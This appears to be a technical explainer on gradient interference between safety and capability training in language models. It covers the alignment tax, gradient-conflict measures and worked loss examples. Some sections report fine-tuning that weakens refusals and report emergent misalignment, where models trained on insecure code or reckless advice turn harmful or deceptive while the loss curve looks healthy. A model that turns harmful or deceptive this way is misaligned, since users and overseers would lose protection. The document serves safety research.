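# Detecting gradient interference between safety and capability training

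## Interference between safety and capability training, and why it is measured

Developers train large language models for capabilities, such as predicting text, solving mathematics problems and writing working code, and for safety, such as refusing harmful requests and answering honestly. Both kinds of training adjust the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so an adjustment that helps one objective can damage the other. Interference occurs when a model does worse on one objective than it would have if developers had not also trained it for the other.

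Safety training and capability training can each undo some of what the other achieved. If a model loses mathematical skill during safety training, its developer has a reason to do less safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that reduces capability only slightly. Conversely, a customer who trains a safe model further on harmless data may end up with a model that helps with harmful requests. Test scores at the end of a run can reveal either loss, but they come late and do not identify which part of training caused it. Researchers therefore also compute how a training step taken for one objective affects the other.

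### How a training step works

Training uses a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Together, the entries give the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

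How far the parameters move depends on the learning rate, a small factor that multiplies the gradient at each step. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so the training program estimates it from a batch, often a few dozen examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the parameters. Adam, which is common in language-model training, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each parameter's step.

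The safety loss is the loss on examples of safe behaviour, such as harmful questions paired with refusals. The capability loss is the loss on examples of a capability, such as worked mathematics problems. The gradients of these losses at a given point in training are the safety gradient and the capability gradient, and most of what follows concerns the angle between them.

### Where the two objectives meet

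The simplest way to train for safety and capability together is to minimise a combined loss, the capability loss plus the safety loss multiplied by a weight. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe four published defences that do this. They found that no single weight suited every task. Safety held up over a wide range of weights for code generation, but only a narrow range for mathematics. Mixing safety examples into the training batches works in much the same way, because their share of the data acts as the weight. *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic alignment data during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where it had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

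Developers often train a model for capability first and then run a separate safety stage, in which the loss contains no term for the skills the model already has. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of an old problem, in which a network forgets earlier tasks while it learns new ones. This case is harder than usual because both the data and the kind of loss can change between stages.

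Capability training can also come after safety training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Companies sell it as a service, so it often starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and uses only a customer's task data, with no safety examples.

The remaining setting is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them with a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses several rewards that a program can check, aiming to raise safety without lowering general capability. A reward is a loss with its sign reversed, so the analysis below still applies, but the training data are now the model's own answers, which change as the model does.

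### The alignment tax and its reverse

Researchers call the capability lost to safety training the alignment tax, or the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as a difference in test scores,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the parameters before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the parameters after it.

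The term "alignment tax" is older than the research that studies it through gradients. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured such a tax without changing the models' parameters. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each test question. On two Python programming tests, the small models did clearly worse with this prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. An alignment tax in this broad sense can therefore occur without training, and so without conflicting gradients.

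In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and its scores fell on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these drops, and human raters liked the resulting model just as much.

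In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning training made a model less safe, and that subsequent safety training lowered its reasoning accuracy. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on long worked solutions, then fine-tuned the resulting model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. They used two safety datasets: DirectRefusal, which paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal, and SafeChain, which had long reasoning before the answer. Accuracy is the average over three mathematics and science tests, and the harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

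| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the harmful score. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also reduced accuracy to below its level before reasoning training.

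Capability training can make a model less safe even when it involves no reasoning training or harmful data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on school mathematics problems and, separately, on database queries. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 1.5% of malicious instructions. Training on the mathematics data raised this to 7.6% after five passes and 14.5% after twenty. Training on the database queries raised it to 28.5% after five passes and 45% after twenty.

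These before-and-after numbers don't show what causes the tax. Sun and colleagues, whose method is based on gradient interference, list other possible causes: the choice of data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings, and tests that react to small changes. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think in one fixed short sentence, and that alone could make it fail mathematics tests.

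### What a capability step does to the safety loss

Suppose that the parameters $\theta$ move by a small amount $\delta$. The standard approximation for the change in a smooth function gives the new safety loss as

$$L_s(\theta+\delta) \approx L_s(\theta) + g_s\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_s\,\delta .$$

Here $g_s$ is the safety gradient, and the dot is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. $H_s$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss, which records its curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. A plain gradient step on the capability loss, with learning rate $\eta$ and capability gradient $g_c$, moves the parameters by $\delta = -\eta g_c$. Putting that in gives

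$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\, g_s\cdot g_c \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_c^\top H_s\, g_c .$$

If the inner product is negative, the first term is positive and the capability step raises the safety loss. The inner product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it has the same sign as the cosine. This cosine is called the gradient cosine similarity, and a negative value at some point in training is called a gradient conflict.

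A model with two parameters might have capability gradient $g_c = (4, 3)$ and safety gradient $g_s = (-4, 3)$. Their inner product is $-16 + 9 = -7$, and both have length 5, so their cosine is $-7/25 = -0.28$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first-order term of a capability step raises the safety loss by 0.07. If the safety loss has curvature 2 along the first parameter and 10 along the second, then $g_c^\top H_s g_c = 2\cdot16 + 10\cdot9 = 122$, and the second-order term adds 0.006. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order term grows tenfold to 0.70, while the second-order term grows a hundredfold to 0.61.

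Because of the curvature term, the sign of the cosine can wrongly predict whether a step raises or lowers the safety loss. If the safety gradient is changed to $(4, -3)$, the cosine becomes $+0.28$, and a step at learning rate 0.01 now lowers the safety loss by about 0.064. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first term contributes $-1.40$ and the curvature term $+2.44$, so the safety loss rises even though the cosine is positive.

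The formula describes a step on capability alone. With a combined loss, the step also contains the safety gradient. If both losses in the earlier conflicting pair have a weight of one, the combined gradient is $(0, 6)$. Its inner product with each of the two gradients is 18, so at learning rate 0.01 both losses fall by about 0.18. The conflict only slows these decreases, since a step on safety alone would have lowered the safety loss by 0.25. In this example, if the capability weight stays at one, the safety loss rises, to first order, only when its own weight is below 0.28.

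To first order, a safety step changes the capability loss by $-\eta\, g_s\cdot g_c$, the same amount by which a capability step changes the safety loss. The cosine therefore doesn't show which objective will suffer more. That depends on the step lengths, the loss weights and the two curvatures. In real runs, noise from small batches and the optimizer's rescaling of each step make the cosine harder to interpret.

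### Origins of the negative-cosine test, 2017 to 2020

The test originated in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, and multi-task learning, where it learns them together. It was later applied to safety training.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored a few examples from each past task. Before each training step, they computed the inner product of the new gradient with the gradient on each task's stored examples. If any product was negative, they replaced the new gradient with the closest one that made no product negative. On twenty handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle, the network's average accuracy after one pass through the data was 86% with this rule and 53% without it. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing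 Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, used the sign of the inner product between the gradients on two individual examples, calling a positive product "transfer" and a negative one "interference".

In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used the cosine between a helper task's gradient and the main task's gradient to decide whether the helper was still useful, and dropped the helper's gradient whenever the cosine was negative. In image recognition, the cosine was higher for related pairs of classes, such as two breeds of sled dog, and mostly negative for unrelated pairs, such as a traffic light and a rock python. In the unrelated case they tested, training on both tasks gave worse results on the main task than training on it alone.

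Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, made the negative cosine the standard definition of conflict. Their remedy, a form of gradient projection, subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_c' = g_c - \frac{g_c\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s .$$

For the conflicting pair above, this gives $g_c' = (2.88, 3.84)$, whose inner product with $g_s$ is zero. The test has changed little since. *NeuronGuard* (2026) applies it at every step of fine-tuning a safe model and reports a negative inner product between the safety and task gradients in a large fraction of steps.

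### Conflict, interference and trade-off

Riemer and colleagues defined interference by the sign of an inner product of gradients, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) still defines it by the sign at a single step. This usage makes it easy to confuse three things that require different evidence: gradient conflict at one step, interference over a whole run, and a trade-off that no training method could avoid.

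Gradients can conflict during training without making the final result worse. Let the capability loss be $\tfrac12 x^2$ and the safety loss $\tfrac12 (x+y)^2$. At the point $x=1$, $y=-3$, the capability gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-2, -2)$, so they conflict strongly, with a cosine of about $-0.71$. Yet both losses are zero at the origin, and gradient descent on their sum converges there with any reasonably small learning rate. Training on the safety loss alone could do no better than zero, so there is no interference. Du and colleagues warned that the cosine is a local quantity, and that a negative value at one step does not show that the helper task slows the main one over the run.

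Yu and colleagues did not think conflict was harmful by itself either. They proposed that it does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high, because the step then improves the dominant objective less than expected and worsens the other more than expected. In their illustration, two curved valleys meet at points where both losses are lowest. The Adam optimizer reaches the floor of one valley and stalls there before reaching any of those points.

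A stall like that is interference without a trade-off, which also occurs in language models. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make it safer. Its score fell from 3.33 to 1.57 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and from 34.2 to 31.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then repeated the training with a projection that removed from the safety gradient the directions that mattered for general skills. This time the model scored 3.35 on SimpleQA and 34.5 on GPQA, and all four safety scores were higher than without the projection. The losses on SimpleQA and GPQA were therefore avoidable. Other losses remained. On AdvGLUE, a robustness test, the model lost about 3 points without the projection and 3.5 with it, and the projection left most of a one-point loss on IFEval, a test of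 following instructions.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. The experiments do not support so strong a claim. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA accuracy fell from 49.5% to 41.4% while its harmful score rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost capability without becoming safer, which is hard to describe as a trade-off. *SAVeR$^2$* defines the tax so that it can be zero, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and capability together instead of assuming a loss. Repeated failures to avoid a loss cannot prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a single run that improves both safety and capability would refute it.

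Proving that two objectives trade off requires analysing the objectives themselves. Du and colleagues give a one-parameter example with losses $(\theta-10)^2$ and $\theta^2$. No value of $\theta$ minimises both, so there is a trade-off. Yet at $\theta=-20$ the gradients point the same way and their cosine is 1. At $\theta=5$, the minimum of the equally weighted sum, the gradients cancel and their cosine is $-1$. The cosine is also $-1$ at any minimum of a combined loss where the separate gradients are not both zero, so a single cosine reading may depend as much on how far training has progressed as on how compatible the objectives are.

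*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the capability a model must lose when trained on a combined safety and capability loss. The bound is the weight on the safety loss times a sum over the prompts that appear in both datasets, where each prompt contributes according to how far its desired safe answer differs from its desired capable one. A question about picking locks would add to the sum if it were paired with a refusal in one dataset and instructions in the other. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero. The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to produce the desired answers and that training reaches the exact minimum of the combined loss, so it does not cover capability lost during an actual training run.

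The experiments on Llama-2-7B fit the theory. The capability gap was smallest for code data, which overlapped little with the alignment data, and larger for general instructions, which overlapped a lot. However, the alignment data were ordinary instructions with answers by GPT-4, not refusals of harmful requests. The result is therefore evidence that overlap matters, but it doesn't measure the size of any trade-off between safety and capability.

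## What a smooth combined loss can and cannot show

Every training program records the combined loss as it runs, so the loss curve is the first evidence a developer has about interference, and it takes no extra work to collect. However, the safety and capability objectives can interfere even when the combined loss falls smoothly, as two examples small enough to work by hand show.

### Why smoothness looks like evidence

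Strong conflict between the safety and capability gradients can make a loss curve rough. If both gradients are large and point in nearly opposite directions, their sum is a small difference between two large quantities, and its direction can flip from batch to batch as the examples change. The parameters then move back and forth, and where the curvature is high, these steps overshoot and the loss jumps. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) identifies unstable training as one possible result of simply adding conflicting preferences together. A smooth curve is therefore mild evidence against repeated, strong conflict of this kind.

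The same paper names poor trade-offs as another possible result, and those need not disturb the curve at all. *See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025), which is about models that process both images and text, derives how much a small step on the sum of two losses changes that sum. With $g_c$ for the capability gradient and $g_s$ for the safety gradient multiplied by its loss weight, the change is

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\left(\|g_c\|^2+\|g_s\|^2+2\,g_c\cdot g_s\right).$$

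A conflict makes the last term negative, so the combined loss falls by less. But the bracket equals $\|g_c+g_s\|^2$, which is never negative, so to first order a conflict can slow the fall of the combined loss but not reverse it.

The separate losses have no such protection. *CORD* (2026), a method for training agents on two losses at once, gives the corresponding formula for one of them. For the capability loss it is

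$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\left(\|g_c\|^2+g_c\cdot g_s\right),$$

which is positive whenever $g_c\cdot g_s$ is below $-\|g_c\|^2$. This happens when the gradients conflict and the safety gradient is long enough to outweigh the capability gradient along its own direction.

These formulas hold for very small steps, but a standard guarantee covers larger ones. *Dual Optimal* (2026) states it next to a formal definition of gradient conflict. If the curvature of a loss never exceeds some number $M$, a gradient step with a learning rate $\eta$ of at most $1/M$ lowers that loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$. The guarantee also applies to a weighted sum of two losses if the sum's curvature is bounded in this way. With a small enough learning rate and gradients computed over all the data, the combined loss then falls at every step until its gradient reaches zero, however badly the two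 objectives conflict.

### Opposed objectives with a smooth total

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, with capability loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and safety loss $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$. The capability loss is lowest at $x=1$ and the safety loss at $x=-1$, so no value of $x$ minimizes both. The combined loss is $x^2+1$ and its gradient is $2x$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.8. Starting from $x=3$, training goes as follows.

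| Step | $x$ | Capability loss | Safety loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 8.000 | 10.000 |
| 1 | 2.400 | 0.980 | 5.780 | 6.760 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 1.966 | 1.966 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.874 | 1.104 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.466 | 0.535 | 1.001 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 1.000 |

The combined loss falls smoothly, and its distance from the final value of 1 shrinks by 36% at each step. But the capability loss drops almost to zero by step 5 and then climbs back towards 0.5. Training on capability alone would have brought it to zero and kept it there, so the remaining 0.5 is due to safety training. Between steps 5 and 20, the safety loss falls by 1.43 and the capability loss rises by 0.47, but the combined curve shows only the net fall of 0.97.

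The gradient cosine similarity does show the change, but not in advance. As in Du and colleagues' one-parameter example, it is $-1$ between the two minima and $1$ outside them, so here it changes sign at step 5.

### Identical objectives with an unstable total

Now let both losses be $5x^2$. The objectives agree perfectly, so their gradients have a cosine of 1 wherever they are nonzero. Each loss has curvature 10, so the combined loss, $10x^2$, has curvature 20. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-20\eta$. When $\eta$ exceeds 0.1, this factor is below $-1$, so every step jumps over the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. With $\eta=0.11$ and a start of $x=1$, the combined loss goes from 10 to 14.4 to 20.7 and keeps growing.

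With a learning rate of 0.15, training on either loss alone converges quickly, because the factor is $1-10\eta=-0.5$ and the loss shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step. Training on the sum at the same learning rate quadruples the loss at each step. A developer who saw both separate runs converge and the combined run diverge might well blame a conflict between the objectives, even though the two losses are the same function.

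In practice, loss curves can also be rough for reasons unrelated to competing objectives. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), changes to the network's normalisation layers and an optimizer setting stopped the loss spikes. Smoothness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compatibility, because the opposed losses have a smooth total and the total of the identical losses can be unstable.

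### What a total hides

The combined loss adds up objectives, and each objective's loss is itself an average over examples. Damage can disappear at either level.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show how a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another in reinforcement learning, where the combined reward should rise. They consider a model that gives one of two answers to a prompt. Each training step multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of the step size times its combined reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a refusal earns 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while a harmful answer earns 0 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so the combined rewards are 1 and 2. If the model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time at first and the step size is 1, it gives that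 answer 94% of the time after five steps. The average combined reward rises steadily from 1.10 to 1.94, while the average safety reward falls from 0.90 to 0.06. Lu and Jiang also saw accuracy fall in real multi-reward training while the rewards for brevity and clarity improved.

Averaging over examples can hide damage within a single objective, because the average can rise while results on particular problems get worse. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one trained on several domains together. With 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the multi-domain model did better overall, but it did worse on 11 problems, better on 16, and the same on 3. Some of those 11 losses are probably due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by several percentage points on a problem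 that each solves about half the time.

### Abrupt changes beneath a smooth curve

Averages can also conceal when learning happens. If a model acquires many skills, each abruptly but at a different time, the sum of many sudden drops is a gentle slope. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops with a method called POLCA. It follows the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, and it divides the movement of the parameters into components along chosen directions, mostly those in which the loss curves most sharply. For a token $x$ and a direction $b$ of length one, the change in loss due to movement along $b$ is roughly

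$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

the slope of that token's loss along $b$ times the distance moved along $b$, to which POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives one curve per token and direction. An algorithm then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. The model's average loss flattened after about 1,000 steps. A group counted as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves, on average, accelerated most sharply after that point. By this measure, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on the tokens' ordinary loss curves. POLCA also isolated the skill of carrying a digit. In its purest group, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 51% in the purest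 group based on ordinary curves.

On a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical constructions, and for some pairs of groups, the loss on one rose as the loss on the other fell. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved as a mirror image of the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises, so the total loss could fall while the loss on one of the two groups rose.

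Both models are tiny, and the breakthroughs occur in components of the loss. The ordinary loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth, so a hidden breakthrough doesn't necessarily mean that the model's output changed suddenly. A detail of the data cleaning may matter more for interference. Kangaslahti and colleagues kept only directions along which the average loss fell, and then, for each direction, discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it. This removed an average of 2,361 of 5,000 tokens in the arithmetic model and 6,656 of 12,600 in the Wikipedia model, so movement that lowered the average loss raised the loss on roughly half the tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this to mean that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens, which is plausible if most of the rises were small.

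*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) provides earlier evidence for the same conclusion. A language model whose training had suppressed one kind of grammatical attention later learned to use contexts of different lengths in a series of separate jumps, while its validation loss declined gradually. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found the opposite for a set of tasks on which larger models seem to improve all at once. During training, accuracy on those tasks rose smoothly as the model got better at predicting text. So a smooth loss often does accompany smooth progress. But those tasks measured capabilities, which better text prediction tends to improve, and the models had no second training objective that might get worse.

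### Behaviour that changes while the loss barely moves

A drop in safety is especially easy to miss in an average loss, because a few tokens can decide whether an answer is safe. Suppose that 1% of the examples are harmful requests, that answers average 100 tokens, and that the first token settles whether the model refuses. If the probability of a refusing first token falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss on that token rises by 1.10. Only one token in 10,000 is affected, so the average loss rises by 0.00011. The model now refuses 30% of harmful requests instead of 90%, but the change is too small to see on the loss curve.

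Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, even while the training task seems to be going well. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, separately fine-tuned the same models on secure code. Each run lasted about 40 steps, and they saved roughly eight checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they tested how well the model had learned to write insecure code. They also had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

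In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the alignment score stayed level with the secure-code version's until step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task. The score then dropped sharply and finished about 3 points lower. A second run with a different random seed ended with a gap of 4.4 points. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before a significant gap appeared. The average correlation between task progress and alignment over training was only 0.07.

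Only two of the twelve models became misaligned with both random seeds. The checkpoints were also several steps apart, so an apparent sharp drop could have been a decline spread over a few steps. Schreiber and Goldstein tracked task scores, so they did not directly show that the loss stayed flat while behaviour changed. They did show that a model can appear to have nearly finished learning its task before most of the damage begins. With reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned, and much earlier in training.

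Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared behaviour with training loss when fine-tuning 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and a few others, on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss fell, even though the loss curve looked healthy in some runs, dropping quickly and then levelling off. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on the financial data to look for a run with equal or lower loss and clearly better behaviour, but found none.

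Neither set of experiments had a safety term in the loss, so the curve was unlikely to show a decline in safety. Adding safety examples only partly solves this problem. *Selective Generalization*, a study of how to keep a model aligned during fine-tuning, mixed a limited set of alignment data into the training examples. The model overfitted to that data while its alignment on other questions got worse. Weighting the alignment data heavily enough to prevent this made the model worse at its task. A falling safety loss can therefore mean that the model has learned the safety examples without becoming safer in general.

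### Evidence in published reports

Published safety work generally uses test scores to support claims of compatibility, and these are better evidence than a smooth loss. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models trained on alignment data lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average across capability benchmarks. Factual knowledge and instruction following held steady, but some reasoning scores fell. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so part of that difference may be due to chance. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final stages. OpenAI gave three models the same reasoning training and found no significant differences in general capability, as measured by a graduate-level science test and competitive programming problems.

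*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a single language-modelling loss for safety and general examples, so the total had no separate safety term to inspect. The paper instead reported the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, which fell from 25.4% to 4.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on general tasks, which rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. Because these changes are measured against the starting model, they cannot show whether general accuracy would have risen further without the safety examples.

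*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) comes closer to answering that question for agents that operate a computer. Training on capability data alone gave 49.0% success on ordinary tasks and 6.7% avoidance of attacks. Adding two kinds of safety data, refusals and examples of handling risks, gave 49.7% success and 66.3% avoidance with the same number of training steps. The paper concludes that safety supervision is compatible with learning the tasks. However, adding only the risk-handling examples gave 53.2% success and 13.0% avoidance, so the refusals may have lowered task success by about 3.5 points while providing most of the gain in avoidance.

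The argument from smoothness appears outside safety research. *Modeling Multiple Views via Implicitly Preserving Global Consistency and Local Complementarity* (2022), on learning from several views of the same data, plots its losses separately and says that all of them converge smoothly, "which proves" that their gradients do not conflict. Separate plots are more informative than a single total, but they don't prove this. In the opposed example above, both losses also converge smoothly, each to 0.5, even though their gradients there point in exactly opposite directions. The paper also notes that its full model converged slightly more slowly than a version with one component removed. Conflict could cause such a slowdown, but so could simply having an extra loss term.

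*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) makes a similar argument about a speech model that alternates between speaking and silent reasoning. Its developers had worried that the constant switching would prevent convergence, but the training loss fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over more than 200,000 steps, and the validation loss also fell. They took this as strong evidence that the approach was effective. The curves do show that training was stable and that the model learned the mixture and generalized to examples it had not trained on. They cannot show whether speaking or reasoning suffered from the combination, because they pool both kinds of token.

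### Separate curves for each objective

A smooth combined loss shows only that the optimizer is stable on the weighted total at the chosen learning rate. This is useful to know because a run that diverges can't be used to study anything else. To learn about the individual objectives, a developer needs to measure at least a held-out loss and a behavioural score for each one, repeatedly during training.

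The model cannot lower the held-out loss just by memorising its training examples. Recording this loss separately for safety and capability would have exposed the problem in the opposed example soon after step 5. A behavioural score, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses or mathematics problems it solves, is based on the model's own answers. It can reveal a failure like the one in *Selective Generalization*, provided that the test questions differ in kind from the training examples. If they come from the same narrow source, the held-out loss and the behavioural score can both look good while safety declines elsewhere.

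*StepSafe* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement-learning method for safety intervention, plots attack success rate and the model's usefulness separately, every 10 steps over 250 training steps, on 750 validation episodes. With StepSafe, attacks succeeded less often and usefulness rose. With one competing method, usefulness rose because the model stopped preventing attacks, and with another, the model swung between preventing attacks and being useful. A single score combining attack success and usefulness could have hidden either pattern.

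A behavioural score may also need to be split by type of prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model for safety and tracked its probability of refusing a toxic prompt, a prompt that only looked toxic, and a normal one. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing the normal prompt reached about 10%. An overall refusal rate would have mixed this unwanted change with the intended one. The timing of measurements also matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs of about 40 steps, a single test at the end would have missed the period when the model had learned the task and was still aligned.

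Separate curves can still look normal when there is interference. If the opposed example starts at $x=-3$ instead of $x=3$, the capability loss falls from 8 to 0.5 without ever rising. The curve does not show that training on capability alone would have brought the loss to zero.

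## How learning rate and loss scale distort the loss curve

The shape of a loss curve depends on the training settings as well as the objectives. A high learning rate can make the curve jagged even when the objectives agree, and a small loss weight can keep it flat while safety gets much worse. Logging a few extra numbers during training is enough to catch most of these distortions.

### The stability limit

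In the earlier example of two identical losses, training diverged once the learning rate passed 0.1. The same happens along any direction whose curvature $\lambda$ makes $\eta\lambda$ exceed 2, so plain gradient descent is stable only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$, known as the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

Adam has a similar limit. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, show that it becomes unstable when the sharpness, measured after Adam's rescaling of the parameters, reaches

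$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and $\beta_1$ controls how long past gradients influence Adam's updates. At the common value $\beta_1=0.9$, the fraction equals 19.

Adding a safety term can increase the curvature, as it did with the identical losses, so a learning rate that worked for capability alone may then exceed the limit.

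One check is to rerun the unstable part of training from the same checkpoint at half the learning rate. If the spikes disappear, the steps were too long for the curvature. The objectives may still conflict, because a lower learning rate also reduces the effects of a real conflict. Keeping the rate low permanently can also hurt training. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, a much lower learning rate prevented loss spikes, but training converged more slowly and finished at a higher loss.

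A badly chosen learning rate can also make training look stuck because of conflicting objectives. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer et al., 2023) revisits a two-parameter problem that an earlier paper had used to show that training on a plain sum of losses can get stuck. The earlier paper used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and at that rate training from at least one of three starting points failed to reach the minimum within 100,000 steps. At 0.01, training from all three reached it within 9,015 steps, and at 0.1 within 709. All the runs used the same losses, and none used a method to resolve the conflicting gradients.

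### The edge of stability

Even a well-tuned run may reach the stability limit and have an uneven loss curve. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with gradients computed over all the data. The sharpness kept rising until it reached $2/\eta$, then hovered there. From that point on, the loss rose and fell over short periods but still declined over long ones.

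In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200. The parameters then oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked, but training recovered by itself. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began climbing towards the new limit of 300. A rate cut may therefore smooth the curve only for a while. Training could stay below the limit throughout, but one network then needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

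Language models train on batches, and *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that batch training can be unstable even when the sharpness of the full loss is below $2/\eta$, because the curvature measured on individual batches can be above it. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for negative curvature, and simulated further training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

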